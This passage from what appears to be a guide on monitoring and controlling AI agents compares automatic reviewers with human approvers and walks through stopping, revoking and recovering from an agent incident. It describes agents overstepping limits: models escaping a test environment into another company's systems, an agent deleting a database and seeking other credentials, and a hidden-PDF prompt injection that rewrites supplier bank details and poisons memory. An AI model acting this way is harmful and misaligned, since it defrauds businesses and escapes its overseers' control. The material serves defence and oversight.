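| Reviewer and test | Dangerous cases caught | Legitimate cases wrongly flagged |
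|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only | 93.4% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 83% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% |

Claude Code's 0.4% false-alarm rate is the most useful figure here because it comes from ordinary work, a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The 83% catch rate is much less certain because it comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. If both rates held for the million calls above, the reviewer would raise about 4,000 false alarms and catch about eight of the ten malicious calls, so about one alert in 480 would be real.

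In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Office instructions are often just as vague. A clerk who asks the agent to sort out a supplier's account probably doesn't mean it can change the bank details.

Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Hidden text in a document therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, but the reviewer also can't tell where a value came from. If the agent proposes a payment to an account number, the payment system has to check whether the number came from the supplier register or from a fraudster's PDF.

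A false-alarm rate from one setting may predict little about another. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged 3.8% of legitimate sessions on one benchmark and 31.3% on the other. Detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did even worse, and none did better than chance on AgentDojo. New tools can also increase false alarms. One trained detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of legitimate sessions when it recognized every tool's name, and 74% when the researchers hid all the names. A company should measure false alarms on its own agent's work, and again whenever it adds tools.

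These automatic reviewers are far from perfect, but people may do worse. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task with an agent and decided whether to approve its commands. During each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

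Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the testers and the product would each have blocked. Still, the gap is very large. The testers' decline over a session also fits the older warning that tired people approve unsafe actions. Adding these testers as a second check would have helped little, because they caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed.

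People seem to consider some decisions more carefully than others. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Many of those rejections may concern taste more than danger, but they show that users don't approve everything by reflex. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For payments, reviewing a few complete cases a day is probably a better use of a clerk's attention than reviewing hundreds of individual calls.

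### Stopping a task and revoking its access

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised companies to make sure they can interrupt or halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions.

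Halting an agent takes two separate acts, as OpenAI explains, and each leaves a gap without the other:

- **Stopping only.** The company ends the agent's task, but a token that the agent has already passed to another service may still work. An attacker who has copied the token can use it too, and so can a second agent that received part of the task.
- **Revoking only.** The company cancels the agent's credentials, but the process keeps running. It can finish work that the payment system has already accepted, send out data it has already read, or look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did.

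Cancelling an agent's credentials at the broker stops the broker from issuing new tokens, but existing tokens may remain valid until they expire. The company therefore also has to make the payment system and the supplier register reject those tokens, and test one to confirm that it fails. The stop command has to end the harness's process, because a message asking the agent to stop only adds text to its prompt, which the agent may not obey.

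### An incident in accounts payable

Suppose the agent can still edit the supplier register. On Monday, hidden text in a PDF makes it replace the packaging supplier's account number with a fraudster's. The agent also saves a note in its memory that this supplier confirms new bank details by email. On Thursday, the supplier asks why nobody has paid its latest invoice. By then, one payment of €4,800 has left the bank, a clerk has approved another of €3,600 for Friday, and a third of €2,400 is still a draft. OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn.

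To stop the agent, the company ends its running tasks and revokes its credentials. It also has to pause the invoices mailbox, because the next email would otherwise start a new task. Clerks stop releasing the agent's drafts, even those that look harmless.

To contain the loss, the company first cancels the draft, withdraws Friday's payment and telephones the bank about the €4,800, which the bank may not be able to recover. Meanwhile, investigators search the traces for the fraudster's account number, other emails from the same sender and every bank detail the agent has changed. They also check whether the agent sent data to an outsider and whether other agents have used the false record. OpenAI advises judging the incident's severity by what has changed, what is still active and which other agents may be exposed.

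Recovery involves repairing records as well as restarting software. Restoring the whole register from Sunday's backup would erase legitimate changes made since then. The company therefore corrects only the affected suppliers' records and phones each of those suppliers on a number it already had. The company still owes the packaging supplier €4,800, whether or not the bank gets the money back.

The company must also repair the agent's memory. It first saves a copy as evidence, then deletes the notes that came from the fraudster's emails and checks the tasks that used them. If the notes don't record where they came from, it is safest to restore a backup from before the first malicious email or clear the memory completely. The agent will then lose some useful notes about suppliers, which clerks can re-enter by hand.

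Before any incident, the company should set the conditions for restarting the agent. Here, it might require that the agent can no longer edit bank details, that the old tokens no longer work, and that a clerk checks every payment for the first two weeks.

To learn from the incident, the company adds the PDF to its test suite and works out which signal should have raised an alert on Monday. An obvious candidate is a change of account followed within days by a payment to the new account. This signal could also trigger an automatic pause, since OpenAI supports automatic responses that the company has approved in advance and kept within clear bounds. People should still decide how to handle serious or ambiguous incidents.

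### How long do detection and recovery take?

There seems to be no adequate evidence on how quickly companies detect agent incidents or recover from them. Neither OpenAI's guide nor the six agencies' guidance gives detection or recovery times. The public cases vary widely. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds, and recovery took three days. Grok's faulty instructions were live for 16 hours, and Anthropic's harmful prompt line was live for four days. These cases became public because something went visibly wrong, so they provide little evidence about incidents that a company caught early or never noticed.

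A company can use drills to measure how long it takes to detect, stop and recover from an agent's bad actions. OpenAI recommends practising for a compromised tool and for an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving an agent broad autonomy. The company should record when the first bad action happened, when somebody noticed, when the agent stopped, when its last access token stopped working and when the records were correct again. A drill that begins with an alert leaves out the time before anyone notices, which was three days in the invoice example. To measure that time, the company can plant a harmless fault without telling the people on duty.

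The longer these times are, the stricter the preventive limits need to be. If the agent can complete €250,000 of payments a day and detection takes three days, as much as €750,000 could be lost before anyone responds. The company can reduce that amount by detecting faults sooner or, much more easily, by lowering the daily limit.
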